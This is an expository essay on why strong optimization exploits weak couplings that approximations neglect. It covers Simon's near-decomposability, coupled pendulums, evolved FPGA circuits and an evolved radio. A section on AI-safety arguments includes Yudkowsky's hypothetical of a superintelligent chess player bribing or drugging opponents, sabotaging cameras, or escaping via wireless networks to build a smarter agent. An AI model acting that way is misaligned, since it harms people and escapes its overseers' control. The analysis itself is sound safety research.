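# Why strong optimization concentrates on the couplings that weak-coupling approximations neglect

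## Weak coupling and the argument that optimization undermines it

A *coupling* is an effect of one part of a system on another. For example, the price of oil affects the price of bread, and a passing lorry shakes a microscope on the third floor. In most systems that people study, such effects are small compared with what happens inside each part, so a model that leaves them out, or adds them at the end as a minor correction, gives nearly correct answers. Such a model is a *weak-coupling approximation*. Engineers use one when they design a radio's amplifier and power supply separately, and physicists use one when they compute an atom's energy levels as if it had no neighbours.

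AI safety researchers have argued since at least 2015 that this habit becomes unreliable under strong optimization. The approximation's good record comes from the states that systems usually occupy. An optimizer is any process that compares many possibilities and keeps the one that scores best, such as evolution, an engineer, or a computer program searching for a better circuit. The states it finds are unusual, and in some of them a coupling that hardly ever matters may decide the outcome. On this view, the harder something optimizes, the more its results depend on effects that the model left out.

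This argument is far from obviously right, because finding and using an obscure coupling takes knowledge or a great many trials, and the same effort may well achieve more on the ordinary part of the task. Which use of effort achieves more depends on conditions that can be written down.

### Near-decomposable systems

Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, gave the classic account of why complex systems can be divided so well into parts. "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) describes what he called nearly decomposable systems, in which the components within each part interact strongly and the parts interact weakly with one another.

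His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, walls that insulate well but not perfectly divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the temperatures at first differ widely from cubicle to cubicle. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal from one another. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

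Simon put this into a table that lists, for every pair of cubicles, how fast heat flows between them per degree of difference. The number is zero if they share no wall, large if they share a partition inside one room, and small if a room wall stands between them. When the cubicles are listed room by room, the large numbers all fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is at most some small ε. In a system with such a table, each part (here, a room) behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. One thermometer per room is therefore enough to predict how temperatures even out across the building, without readings from single cubicles.

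Simon thought this pattern was common. For example, employees of one department deal mostly with each other, and the covalent bonds that hold a molecule together have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, compared with about 10 for a hydrogen bond. He generalized the idea into an "empty world hypothesis" that most things are only weakly connected with most other things, so a tolerable description needs to include only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions. A recent restatement, *Near decomposability of complex networks based on Simon's theory of complexity architecture* (2025), keeps Simon's qualification that links between subsystems may be negligibly weak at their own level but must still be included, in aggregate, at the level above.

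Two of Simon's side remarks raise doubts about weak-coupling approximations. The first is that gravity is much weaker than the electrical forces, yet it governs the motion of planets, because positive and negative charges balance within small bodies and leave almost no net charge at large scales. A coupling that is weaker than another in some circumstances can therefore be stronger in others. Simon also left open whether people understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, or whether it only looks that way because they fail to observe the aspects that are not.

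### In what sense the approximation is good

A state is *typical* if the system is likely to be in it when nobody is steering it toward a goal. An approximation's error may be small over typical states, or it may meet the much stronger condition of being small in every state the system can reach. Everyday success with a model is evidence only for the weaker claim. Whether the stronger one also holds depends on the kind of system.

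For some systems, the weak-coupling approximation holds whatever the starting state. Bousquet and Slotine (2015), in *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, assume that each part is contracting, meaning that two copies of it started in different conditions approach each other exponentially fast. With some further assumptions about how the whole system behaves, they prove that if the coupling ε is below a critical value, the real system eventually settles within a distance of order ε of the state the approximation predicts, regardless of where it started. In a building that meets these conditions, a search over starting temperatures would not find an arrangement in which the heat leak between floors had a large lasting effect.

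The same paper illustrates the limit of the guarantee with a building of two floors with two rooms each. A small air conditioner between an upper and a lower room is meant to bring them to the same temperature, but someone has swapped its thermostats by mistake, so it pumps heat the wrong way. In Bousquet and Slotine's numerical example, the critical coupling is √2/7, about 0.2. At half that value, the building still settles as predicted despite the faulty machine. At 2.5 times the critical value, it has several resting states that the approximation misses, and at five times it is often unstable. Below the critical value, an optimizer that can choose only the starting temperatures therefore gains nothing, but one that can also strengthen the link between the floors might push the coupling past that value.

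The parts also have to settle much faster than the whole. According to *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, numerical work suggests that the method Simon and the economist Albert Ando developed for lumping variables is quite robust when the parts settle long before the whole moves. The standard formula fails for some other systems, presumably because they are not close enough to decomposable.

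The argument has more mathematical support in frictionless mechanical systems, where the effects of the initial state do not die out. Some of these systems would split into independent regular motions if not for a small disturbance. The planets, for example, would each orbit the Sun regularly if they did not also pull on each other. Kolmogorov, Arnold and Moser proved between 1954 and 1963 that many of the regular motions survive a small disturbance for all time. In 1964 Arnold showed that some instead drift far from where the undisturbed system would have kept them. Nekhoroshev then proved in 1971, under technical assumptions, that every solution stays close to its undisturbed counterpart for an exponentially long time. Someone could therefore in principle choose a state that eventually drifts far, but the drift would take a very long time.

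### The argument and its conditions

Suppose that an optimizer gives each state x a score

S(x) = A(x) + C(x),

where A(x) is what the state earns through the part of the system that the task is about, and C(x) is what the coupling adds or takes away. The weak-coupling approximation keeps A and drops C. The argument then runs as follows.

1. In typical states C is small compared with the differences in A between one state and the next. People's experience of the system consists of such states, and it supports dropping C.
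2. An optimizer compares n candidates and keeps the one with the highest S. The number n measures its *optimization power*, and the winner is a *selected state*, chosen because it scores well, however unlikely it would be otherwise.
3. Say that a small fraction p of the candidates has a large C. A single draw will almost never hit one. Among n independent draws the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which comes close to certainty once n is several times 1/p.
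4. If a large C raises the score, these are the candidates that the optimizer tends to keep. The experience behind step 1 then puts no limit on how wrong the approximation is about the selected state.

This claim is about what the evidence covers. It does not establish that any given optimizer will end up relying on any given coupling, and the argument can fail completely if the coupling is small everywhere. Suppose that C stays between −c and c in every available state, for some small c. Then choosing the candidate with the highest A, ignoring the coupling, gives a result at most 2c below the true best, however many candidates there are, because the chosen candidate loses at most c to the coupling and the true best gains at most c from it. For the argument to work, the coupling has to be small on the whole and large somewhere. How soon a search reaches the large values depends on whether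 C is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution.

Four conditions have to hold before an optimizer will put a neglected coupling to use:

1. Some available state makes the coupling's effect large.
2. The optimizer can set the relevant variables finely enough to reach that state.
3. The effect reaches the optimizer's score or its model, so that a candidate with the effect looks better than one without it.
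4. The gain exceeds what the same effort would have brought inside the domain.

The phrase "its score or its model" covers two kinds of optimizer. One builds each candidate and measures the result. It needs no theory of the coupling, because the measurement already includes the coupling's effect. The other calculates the result from a model, so it can't use a coupling the model leaves out, however much computing it does.

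Most of the disagreement is about the last condition. *In-domain effort* is effort spent improving the score through the part of the system that the task is about. It is usually easy, because people have built tools and theories for it. Using a coupling takes *modelling effort*, meaning the trials, computation or knowledge needed to find and control it. A search that ignores weak couplings often loses very little. The argument therefore needs cases in which the gain from the coupling is unusually large, or in which in-domain effort no longer improves the score.

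So far, optimization has made couplings matter through *exploitation*, where a coupling raises the score and the search finds and uses it. Optimization can also make a neglected coupling matter without the search responding to that coupling at all. Suppose the outer walls of Simon's building leak a little heat, so the rooms need heaters. The owner wants a small fuel bill and has promised every tenant at least 19 degrees. For years the heaters have kept the rooms at about 20. One storeroom is cold and cools the neighbouring office by half a degree through their shared wall, which nobody has noticed because the office has stayed above 19. The owner now installs a controller that minimizes fuel use with a model that treats each room separately. The controller lowers every heated room to what the model calculates as 19 degrees, but the office falls to 18.5 because the model leaves out the heat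 lost to the storeroom.

This is *exposure*, in which the coupling is missing from the score and optimization removes the margin that had kept it harmless. The leak is no bigger than before, and it brought no gain in the controller's calculation, so the third condition fails, which is why the controller did not stop in time. Exposure requires much less of an optimizer than exploitation, which depends on discovering a hidden effect. For exposure, the optimizer only has to trim a margin that worsens the score, and a good enough optimizer will eventually do so. An example of exploitation in the same building would be a tenant who pays only for his own heater, turns it off, and relies on the heat that comes through his neighbours' walls.

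Exploitation and exposure call for different remedies. Cutting the coupling or keeping its effects out of the score helps against exploitation. But keeping the effects out of the score is the wrong remedy for exposure, which arises because the score omits them.

Six cases below test the four conditions: circuits designed by search, columns shaped to carry the greatest load, simulated searches, memory chips, chess, and coding agents.

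### A worked example: two oscillators

Consider two pendulums hanging side by side, joined by a weak spring, with only the first set swinging. A model that leaves out the spring predicts that the second will stay at rest. In reality, some energy passes back and forth between them, and how much depends on how closely their natural frequencies match.

Dolfo and Vigué (2016), in *Classical analogue of the continuous transition between the Weisskopf-Wigner exponential decay*, derive the amount for pendulums without friction. Their formula gives the second pendulum's share of the energy, averaged over one swing, as it rises and falls over time. At its largest the share is

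k² / (k² + D²).

Here D is the mismatch, the difference between the two pendulums' frequencies without the spring, and k is the coupling strength. Both are angular frequencies, in radians per second, so the ratio has no unit. The formula holds when both are small compared with the pendulums' average frequency.

Suppose nobody has matched the pendulums, and D is equally likely to take any value between −100k and 100k. In the median case the mismatch is 50k and the largest share is 1/2501, or about 0.04%. Anybody who tried a few such pairs would conclude, correctly for those pairs, that the spring can be ignored. The average over all values of D is about 1.6%, some forty times the median, because a few nearly matched pairs exchange a great deal. Half of that average comes from the 1% of cases with D within k of zero, and tuning D to exactly zero raises the largest share to 100%.

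Drawing pairs at random and keeping the best matched is enough to get most of the way there, as the following medians show.

| Pairs compared | Mismatch of the closest pair | Largest share of energy exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50k | 0.04% |
| 10 | 6.7k | 2.2% |
| 100 | 0.69k | 68% |
| 1,000 | 0.07k | 99.5% |

With 100 draws, the closest pair is on average about k away from a perfect match, and at that distance half of the energy crosses. The spring is equally weak in the first and last rows.

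Weak coupling doesn't limit the share of energy that can be transferred. When the frequencies match exactly, k cancels out of the formula, so even the weakest spring eventually transfers all the energy. A weaker spring takes longer, though, and needs a closer match. The full transfer takes π/k seconds, which is 500 swings when k is a thousandth of the pendulums' frequency. The window of good matches is about 2k wide, so a spring a tenth as strong needs roughly ten times as many draws from a fixed range of frequencies to find one. This is the simplest form of the modelling effort, which grows as the coupling shrinks.

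Friction can eliminate the window. When one pendulum loses energy faster than the other, Dolfo and Vigué find a critical coupling equal to half the difference between the two damping rates. If the coupling is well below this value, the pendulums don't mix strongly even when their frequencies match exactly. In their numerical example, one pendulum has a damping rate of a hundredth of its frequency and the other has none, so the critical coupling is five thousandths of the frequency. The spring with k at a thousandth would be too weak to mix these pendulums strongly, however they were tuned. The first of the four conditions then fails for much the same reason as in the contracting building, where the system also loses its memory before the coupling's effects can accumulate.

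Someone who controls D can also change it while the pendulums swing. *The Classical Bloch Equations* (2014) describes this for two coupled oscillators, one of which holds the energy. Sweeping the mismatch through zero either moves the energy to the other oscillator or leaves it where it was, depending on the speed of the sweep. Someone who controls that one variable can therefore decide where the energy goes, through a link that the approximation ignores.

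The example favors the argument on every condition except the last. The obvious way to get the second pendulum moving is to push it. Matching frequencies to within a thousandth and waiting 500 swings makes sense only for someone who cannot reach the second pendulum or has a reason not to be seen touching it.

### How AI safety writers put the point

Scott Garrabrant and Eliezer Yudkowsky, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made versions of this argument in the 2010s, though neither put it in terms of coupling.

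Garrabrant (2018), in *Optimization Amplifies*, asks why anyone working on AI safety should want mathematical proofs when a scientist's confidence is good enough for asteroids and plagues. His answer is that optimization turns very small probabilities into large ones. He puts the chance that a random draw from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4 at about 0.006%. (That is the chance of landing more than 4 away from zero in either direction. The chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.003%, or one in 32,000, but the error does not affect his point.) The largest of a million draws will almost certainly exceed 4, because on average about 32 of them do.

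His other example is more relevant to neglected couplings. It compares two rules for choosing among numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The first keeps the number furthest from 0.499, and the second keeps the number furthest from 0.501. With ten draws, the two rules give nearly identical results, and the winner is about equally likely to be near 0 or near 1. With a very large number of draws, the winner is almost certainly close to 1 under the first rule and close to 0 under the second. This happens because, under the first rule, any draw above 0.998 beats everything at the lower end. Ten draws contain such a number only 2% of the time, so the winner comes from the upper end 51% of the time. With 3,000 draws, it comes from the upper end 99.9% of the time. With enough draws, then, a shift of 0.002 in the target, too small for any ordinary test to detect, determines which end the winner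 comes from. A small coupling that slightly changes the score can also determine the winner when the leading candidates are otherwise nearly tied.

Garrabrant adds that his argument applies to any optimization, not only to adversaries, because optimization makes small probabilities and small errors unsafe to ignore. He is asking for deep formal understanding of AI systems rather than certainty about their safety. His two examples don't establish whether real systems resemble them. In both, the extreme values are available to select and every draw takes the same effort. People also constantly optimize against one another, and they mostly keep each other in check without a deep theory of human capabilities. If AI needs a stricter standard, it must be because the selection is much stronger or because a failure would do much more harm.

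Yudkowsky's version starts from the world rather than from statistics. He calls a domain *rich* when its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search, and the known rules do not let them confidently rule out that some goal is attainable. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page on his explanatory website Arbital, argues that nearly all of them qualify because most real things are entangled with many other real things. Its example is a chess game played in an actual room. A player could try to win by choosing moves likely to fool this particular opponent, by annoying him, or by bribing him with candy. The player could also drug or shoot him, switch pieces while he looks away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that he appears to have cheated. The most extreme option is to force badly designed circuits to work as a radio, get onto the internet through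 a nearby wireless network, and build a smarter agent there to arrange the rest.

Hardly any of these couplings is weak in the way the spring is weak. A bribe, for example, works at full strength as soon as somebody offers one. These couplings are easy to leave out of a theory of chess because nobody acts on them in typical games. A coupling can thus be negligible on average either because its effect is tiny except in a finely tuned state, or because its effect is large but depends on an action that hardly anyone takes. The chess player doesn't need fine control, but the list doesn't show whether such moves are available or whether they work better than playing good chess.

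Since "almost all" is vague, the page gives a working version of its claim in terms of cognitive uncontainability. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable in some domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and cannot do. The working claim is that people should give any superintelligence at least a one in three chance of being uncontainable, unless its options are as limited as those of a machine that only reports whether statements follow from the standard axioms of set theory. The one in three figure is a judgement rather than a calculated result.

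The definition allows for powerful optimizers that stay within their domain. A novice cannot predict a strong chess program's moves, but knows that it will not knock the board over. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Arbital warns that the tic-tac-toe example holds only if the player cannot act outside the game, and that every game and every computer is part of a much more complicated world.

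In notes for the chess page that he never finished, Yudkowsky also described a limit to this argument. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the Moon, but nobody has to worry that an AI will use it, because as far as anyone can tell, no AI could isolate an effect of it to control. The Moon responds so little, and is subject to so many larger pulls, that the choice of throw makes no useful difference to where it ends up.

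## Circuits designed by search: evolved chips and machine-designed radio components

Any two pieces of metal on a chip form a small accidental capacitor, so a changing voltage on one pushes charge on or off the other. This effect is called parasitic capacitance. Components on the chip also share a power supply, whose voltage dips slightly whenever a nearby transistor switches. Circuit designers know about these couplings and work hard to make sure they can ignore them. A program that searches for circuits by trial and error takes no such precautions, so its results are a good first test of the argument.

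### How conventional design keeps parts apart

A transistor can carry any voltage within its range, but a digital designer uses only two levels, one near zero and one near the supply voltage. Each logic gate amplifies so strongly that its output settles close to one of these levels. If a neighbouring wire shifts a gate's input by a few tenths of a volt, the gate's output barely changes.

In a loop of gates, where an output feeds back into its own input, a tiny difference in delay can change what the loop does next. Designers usually let such loops advance only on the ticks of a common clock, which gives every gate time to settle between ticks. They also keep sensitive wires apart or run grounded metal between them.

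With these rules in force, designers can use Boolean logic to predict what the chip does and ignore the physics of the silicon. The chip is near-decomposable because people built it that way. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, describes the general method. Designers break the system into parts that people can understand one at a time, restrict how the parts interact until the interactions are understandable too, and repeat this at the next level up. Without such restrictions, a designer would have to consider the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon at every stage of the work, which is impractical.

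The rules make circuits slower. Suppose a signal passes through three stages that need 2, 3 and 5 nanoseconds. Without a clock, it would arrive after 10 nanoseconds. With one, every clock cycle has to be long enough for the slowest stage, so the signal takes at least 15 nanoseconds, and designers add a margin for hot or slow chips.

They also exclude many designs. A loudspeaker crossover, for example, usually consists of two independent filters, one that sends low notes to the large speaker and one that sends high notes to the small one. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, describes a crossover that the computer scientist John Koza evolved in simulation, which has many connections between the two halves. The example shows that a crossover can work without separate filters, but not that connecting them improves the sound.

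### A circuit evolved on a real chip

Thompson, then at the University of Sussex, dropped all of these rules. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a computer can rewrite at any time by loading new bits into its memory. His chip, the Xilinx XC6216, has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell computes a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbours, and can also pass signals straight through. No setting of the cells can damage the chip, so a program can try any of them.

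The search could use a 10 by 10 corner of the grid, with one input and one output. The circuit had to tell apart two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

Thompson gave the circuit neither a clock nor a resistor and capacitor to measure time, though he says either would have made the task trivially easy. Each cell passes a signal on in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a path through all 100 cells takes at most half a microsecond, whereas the 10 kHz wave stays high for 50 microseconds at a time. Many people thought the task was impossible.

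The search was a *genetic algorithm*, a program that improves a population of candidates by selection, recombination and mutation. Each candidate is a string of 1,800 bits that sets all 100 cells.

1. Start with 50 random strings.
2. Load each string into the chip and measure how well the resulting circuit performs.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Make the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, where the best string can expect twice as many offspring as the middle one. Splice two parents together with a probability of 70%, and flip 2.7 bits per string on average.
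5. Go back to step 2.

The second step matters most because the algorithm tested every candidate on the physical chip. A tone generator played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an instrument averaged the output voltage over each burst. The score was essentially the difference between the average voltages for the two tones.

Thompson arrived at this score after earlier experiments failed. Those experiments recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Selection can favor a slightly better circuit only if it scores slightly better than its parent.

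The measuring instrument also had a small coupling of its own, because it responded slightly differently to fast and slow waves. A circuit that simply wired the input to the output therefore scored above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson brought their score to zero by correcting the two averages with constants that differ by about 0.7%, a discrepancy that would rarely matter in a voltmeter.

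None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best one put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that made no sense as digital logic. The behaviour looked perfect by generation 3,500, and the last stray pulses disappeared around generation 4,100. The run continued to generation 5,000 and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent testing circuits for five seconds each.

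That comes to about 250,000 measurements, while there are 2¹⁸⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁵⁴², possible strings. The formula for independent draws fits poorly here, because each generation started from the best circuits of the previous one. The search needed only a chain of small improvements. Where such a chain exists, selection can reach states far too rare for n random draws to find, so the optimization power is much greater than one would estimate from the number of candidates alone.

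### Cells with no path to the output

Thompson then worked out which parts of the circuit mattered. He first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output and set aside the rest of the circuit, which was about half of it. Next, a program picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and measured the performance again. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the cell frozen. After many repetitions, the working circuit had shrunk to 32 cells.

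Some of the cells that had to stay unfrozen were ones that the tracing had already ruled out. They had no connecting path to the output, and yet fixing their values made the circuit worse. For those in the top-left corner, the harm was small: a few stray pulses, or a short delay before the output changed. Freezing a cell at the bottom right did severe damage, although the result of its logical function went nowhere. (Two working signals did pass through that cell on their way elsewhere.)

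The automatic procedure nearly missed some of these effects. Freezing certain top-left cells reduced the score by too little for the test to detect, so the program kept them frozen, but the combined loss was easy to see once all of them were frozen. This is a small example of Simon's point that weak links add up. Thompson had to step in and watch the oscilloscope for several minutes after each change.

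It was unclear how the cells affected the rest of the circuit. Thompson suggested that they acted on their immediate neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields. Later work at Sussex found that these cells lay on or beside wires carrying signals whose timing was critical. When the researchers varied the delays of those signals in a simulation, they saw much the same faults as when they interfered with the cells. The unconnected cells therefore probably fine-tuned the delays.

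The circuit's main timekeeping mechanism responds to how long the input stays high. During each high pulse, the feedback loops settle into a fixed state within about 20 nanoseconds, and the researchers could detect no further activity until the pulse ended. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output took the correct value for the pulse's length, so something in the chip had stored how much time had passed.

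The researchers looked for very short pulses circulating undetected and found none. They also ruled out self-heating of the chip. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked. Their best guess was that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, and that the feedback loops then amplified this effect into a clear difference.

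The circuit relied mostly on the unexplained timing mechanism, although retellings of this experiment tend to dwell on the unconnected cells. The mechanism would be a coupling in the strict sense if the charge were stored in a capacitance between two wires, because one part would then be affecting another. If it were a slow process inside a single transistor, it would instead be a detail of that part that the digital description leaves out.

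The experiment shows that an ordinary search, guided only by measurements on the chip, can tune a neglected physical effect finely enough to use it. It provides less evidence about whether this was a good use of effort. The in-domain solution was to use a clock, which the experiment's rules excluded. Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that his circuit needs significantly less silicon than a human designer would use for the same problem, but he made no direct comparison and admits that a brilliant designer might prove him wrong.

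### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit relied on effects inside the chip. A few years later, another search at Sussex found a coupling that reached across the room.

Layzell built a test board, the evolvable motherboard, because ordinary FPGAs give researchers little control over the components and make the results hard to analyse. The board is a grid of computer-controlled switches with sockets for the experimenter's choice of components. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, Bird and Layzell describe a search on this board for a circuit that would oscillate at 25 kHz, using ten transistors and no capacitors. Engineers normally set such a frequency with a resistor and a capacitor, and large capacitors are difficult to put on a chip.

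A random network of transistors rarely oscillates, and preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation confirmed this. The score therefore also rewarded any strong output, including noise, so that the search could rank circuits that did not yet oscillate. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits scored well but did not oscillate stably. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The waves seem to have been steady enough to pass for an oscillation during a two-millisecond measurement.

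A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The board's copper tracks served as the aerial, and an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms provided the input. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close, and it stayed high until the hand moved away or the person touched something earthed.

Radio waves induce voltages in every piece of copper in a laboratory, but these usually have no effect because they are tiny and nothing amplifies them. Here the search had built an amplifier around the coupling. Making a weak coupling decisive is easier with amplification than with the exact tuning of the two pendulums, because the power supply provides the energy and the coupling only has to control it.

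Layzell's other circuits turned out to depend on their surroundings in ways nobody had planned:

- Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because they used its 10-million-ohm resistance as a path to zero volts.
- Some stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, despite good power supplies and extensive filtering. Reloading the circuit restored it, whether the iron was on or off.
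- The same circuits failed if the computer set the switches in a different order while loading them, perhaps because a particular order left a certain charge behind.

Bird and Layzell argue that it is practically impossible to find such a radio in simulation. A programmer has to specify in advance how each outside influence acts on the circuit, and must include only the influences that seem relevant to keep the simulation from becoming too slow. The search can then use only influences that somebody has already thought of. In *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues make the same point about robots. A program that evolves a robot's controller in simulation can combine the given sensors in new ways, but it cannot give the robot a new sense.

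This argument is limited to discovery. Once the experimenters knew that the oscilloscope mattered, they added a single resistor to a standard circuit simulator, and the simulated circuit worked. A search in that simulator could then have used the oscilloscope too. But a simulation of the real oscillators failed to oscillate even with all the parasitic capacitances that the experimenters expected to find, probably because the switches did something that nobody had modelled.

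Simulated searches can find unfamiliar designs. Layzell describes a 4 kHz oscillator that Thompson evolved in a simulation of 100 logic gates, each with a delay of about one nanosecond. It combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, whose difference produced the slow beat. The simulation modelled the delays, so the search could exploit them. But Layzell notes that commercial simulators leave out a great deal, because their developers assume that engineers will use transistors in conventional ways.

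### What a circuit loses by depending on its surroundings

The couplings that made these circuits possible also made them depend on the conditions of the search. Thompson's population evolved at case temperatures within about five degrees of 31°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 43°C, with a 60-watt light bulb beside the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped out for a small part of the time. At 23.5°C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone was faulty instead. Thompson remarks that nobody could reasonably have expected more, because the circuit's only clock was the natural speed of its components, which varies with temperature.

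He also moved the final population to another 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its score there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. At 50 candidates per generation and five seconds each, that is about seven hours of testing, compared with roughly twelve days to reach generation 4,100 the first time. Most of what the search had found therefore did not depend on the original region, and correcting for the rest took little extra testing.

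The transistor oscillators were more sensitive. When Bird and Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%.

An obvious remedy is to test candidates under this variation during the search. Thompson planned to test each one on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supplied with different voltages, and to score it on its performance under all these conditions. The chips could work in parallel, so the search would take no longer. A coupling that exists on only one chip would then add little to the score, so selection would tend to favor effects that all the chips share. He went on to build such an apparatus, which he called the Evolvatron. Later experiments at Sussex also evolved circuits that worked correctly in several areas of a programmable transistor array.

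Bird and colleagues point out that constraining the search makes the circuits more robust but gives up the possible advantages of unconventional design, such as new kinds of sensor. Conventional designers impose the same sort of constraint when they choose a clock and voltage levels in advance so that a design will work on millions of copies of a chip.

### Why the method stayed marginal, and what later repetitions found

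Evolving circuits directly on real chips attracted a lot of attention in the 1990s and then nearly disappeared. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) attribute much of the decline to Xilinx discontinuing its XC6200 series, which was unusual in having a published format for its configuration bits. Manufacturers then moved to undocumented and encrypted formats for cost and security reasons, so researchers could no longer tell which bit controlled what.

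Other explanations are slow evaluation and the difficulty of scaling up to larger circuits. Whitley and colleagues think these are overstated, but they concede that most evolutionary circuit design now takes place in simulation because manufacturers need designs that work on every copy. That seems reason enough. If each chip needs its own search, the modelling effort must be repeated for every unit sold, whereas engineers build precautions into a conventional design once and it then works on every chip.

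Tuning units one by one can be worthwhile when each needs individual treatment anyway. Whitley and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm that adjusted the clock timing of finished chips so that chips whose clock signals had arrived out of step could work together properly. The search supported a conventional design by correcting small manufacturing differences in each chip.

Research on real chips became possible again when programmers worked out the configuration format of another FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented it in 2015. Whitley and colleagues first checked how much nominally identical chips differ. They hand-designed a simple ring of cells with no clock and loaded it onto four chips. It oscillated at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz depending on the chip, a spread of nearly 6%.

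They then evolved a slow pulse oscillator of the type Thompson had made, using a population of 50 circuits over 100 generations. They scored each circuit by how often its voltage rose past a threshold during one second. The best circuit's output stayed high but dipped at irregular intervals. Its pulse count matched the target during the search, but in later measurements it was off by as much as 100 pulses per second.

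On two other chips of the same model, this circuit produced no output, and on a third it ran at a different frequency, about 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C greatly raised the frequency before the output failed, and cooling it again restored the evolved behaviour. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit did nothing for several minutes, until it warmed up.

These results confirm that circuits evolved without a clock depend on a particular chip and temperature. They are weaker evidence that the search used couplings between unconnected parts, because the hand-designed ring also varied from chip to chip. To show that a coupling helped the circuit function, someone has to remove it and measure the loss in performance, as Thompson did by freezing cells.

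Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, repeated the original experiment more closely. They mapped the old Xilinx design onto an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that distinguished the tones, whereas earlier attempts on modern chips had solved only very basic tasks. Thompson's success therefore did not depend on one discontinued product. The new result does not by itself show that unconnected cells contributed again.

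Fritzsch and colleagues also report more than 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches. On the chips that Whitley and colleagues used, loading a candidate took about 3.5 seconds, so loading 250,000 would take about ten days. At 130 times that rate, it would take under two hours. Testing candidates on the tones would then be the slow part, and a shorter test would make the score noisier. Even so, finding a coupling came to take much less effort without any change in the physics of the chip.

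### Radio components designed with a learned model of the field

Some circuits depend on strong coupling from the start. At 60 GHz, a radio wave is 5 millimetres long in air and shorter inside a chip, so metal shapes a fraction of a millimetre across are not negligibly small compared with the wavelength. Every piece of such a shape affects the others through the electromagnetic field. Antennas and transformers rely on this coupling to work, so designers cannot treat it as a minor correction.

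Engineers have traditionally kept the problem manageable by choosing from a few familiar shapes, such as spirals and straight lines, and adjusting a few dimensions. They check the result with a field solver, a program that divides space into small pieces and solves Maxwell's equations, the laws of electricity and magnetism, for all of them. The solver accurately includes the effects that parts have on one another, but it is slow, which limits how many candidates a search can test. Familiar shapes are a very small fraction of the possible ones. A square divided into 20 by 20 tiles, each either metal or empty, can take 2⁴⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹²⁰.

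In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues used deep learning to design structures of arbitrary shape with several connection points, together with the transistor circuits attached to them. They report that the method produces a design in minutes. In such work, designers generally run the solver on many sample patterns and train a neural network on the results to predict how much of a wave entering at one connection leaves at each of the others, at every frequency of interest. A search program then proposes patterns and scores them with the network, and the designer checks the best candidates with the full solver.

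This approach saves time by doing most of the physics computation in advance. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose one run of the solver takes a minute, training needs 100,000 runs, and the trained network returns a result in a thousandth of a second. If training the network itself takes little time, the totals are as follows.

| Candidates examined | Solver for every candidate | Learned model, including its training runs |
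|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 days | 69 days |
| 100,000 | 69 days | 69 days |
| 1,000,000 | 694 days | 69 days and 17 minutes |
| 10,000,000 | 19 years | 69 days and 3 hours |

The learned model saves time only when the number of candidates in a search exceeds the number of training runs. Beyond that point, each further candidate takes almost no extra time. The training runs also serve later designs made with the same materials and dimensions, so a tenth component may need only minutes. The effort of modelling a coupling therefore depends on what people have already computed and how many searches use the results. A coupling that took too long to model for one component can become the quickest way to improve the next.

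The selected candidate needs to be checked with the full solver because a search that keeps the best prediction favours candidates that the network overestimates. If 250,000 candidates were equally good, and the prediction errors were independent and normally distributed, the highest prediction would be too high by about four and a half standard deviations. A network that is accurate for typical patterns can therefore be inaccurate for the selected one, much as a weak-coupling approximation can.

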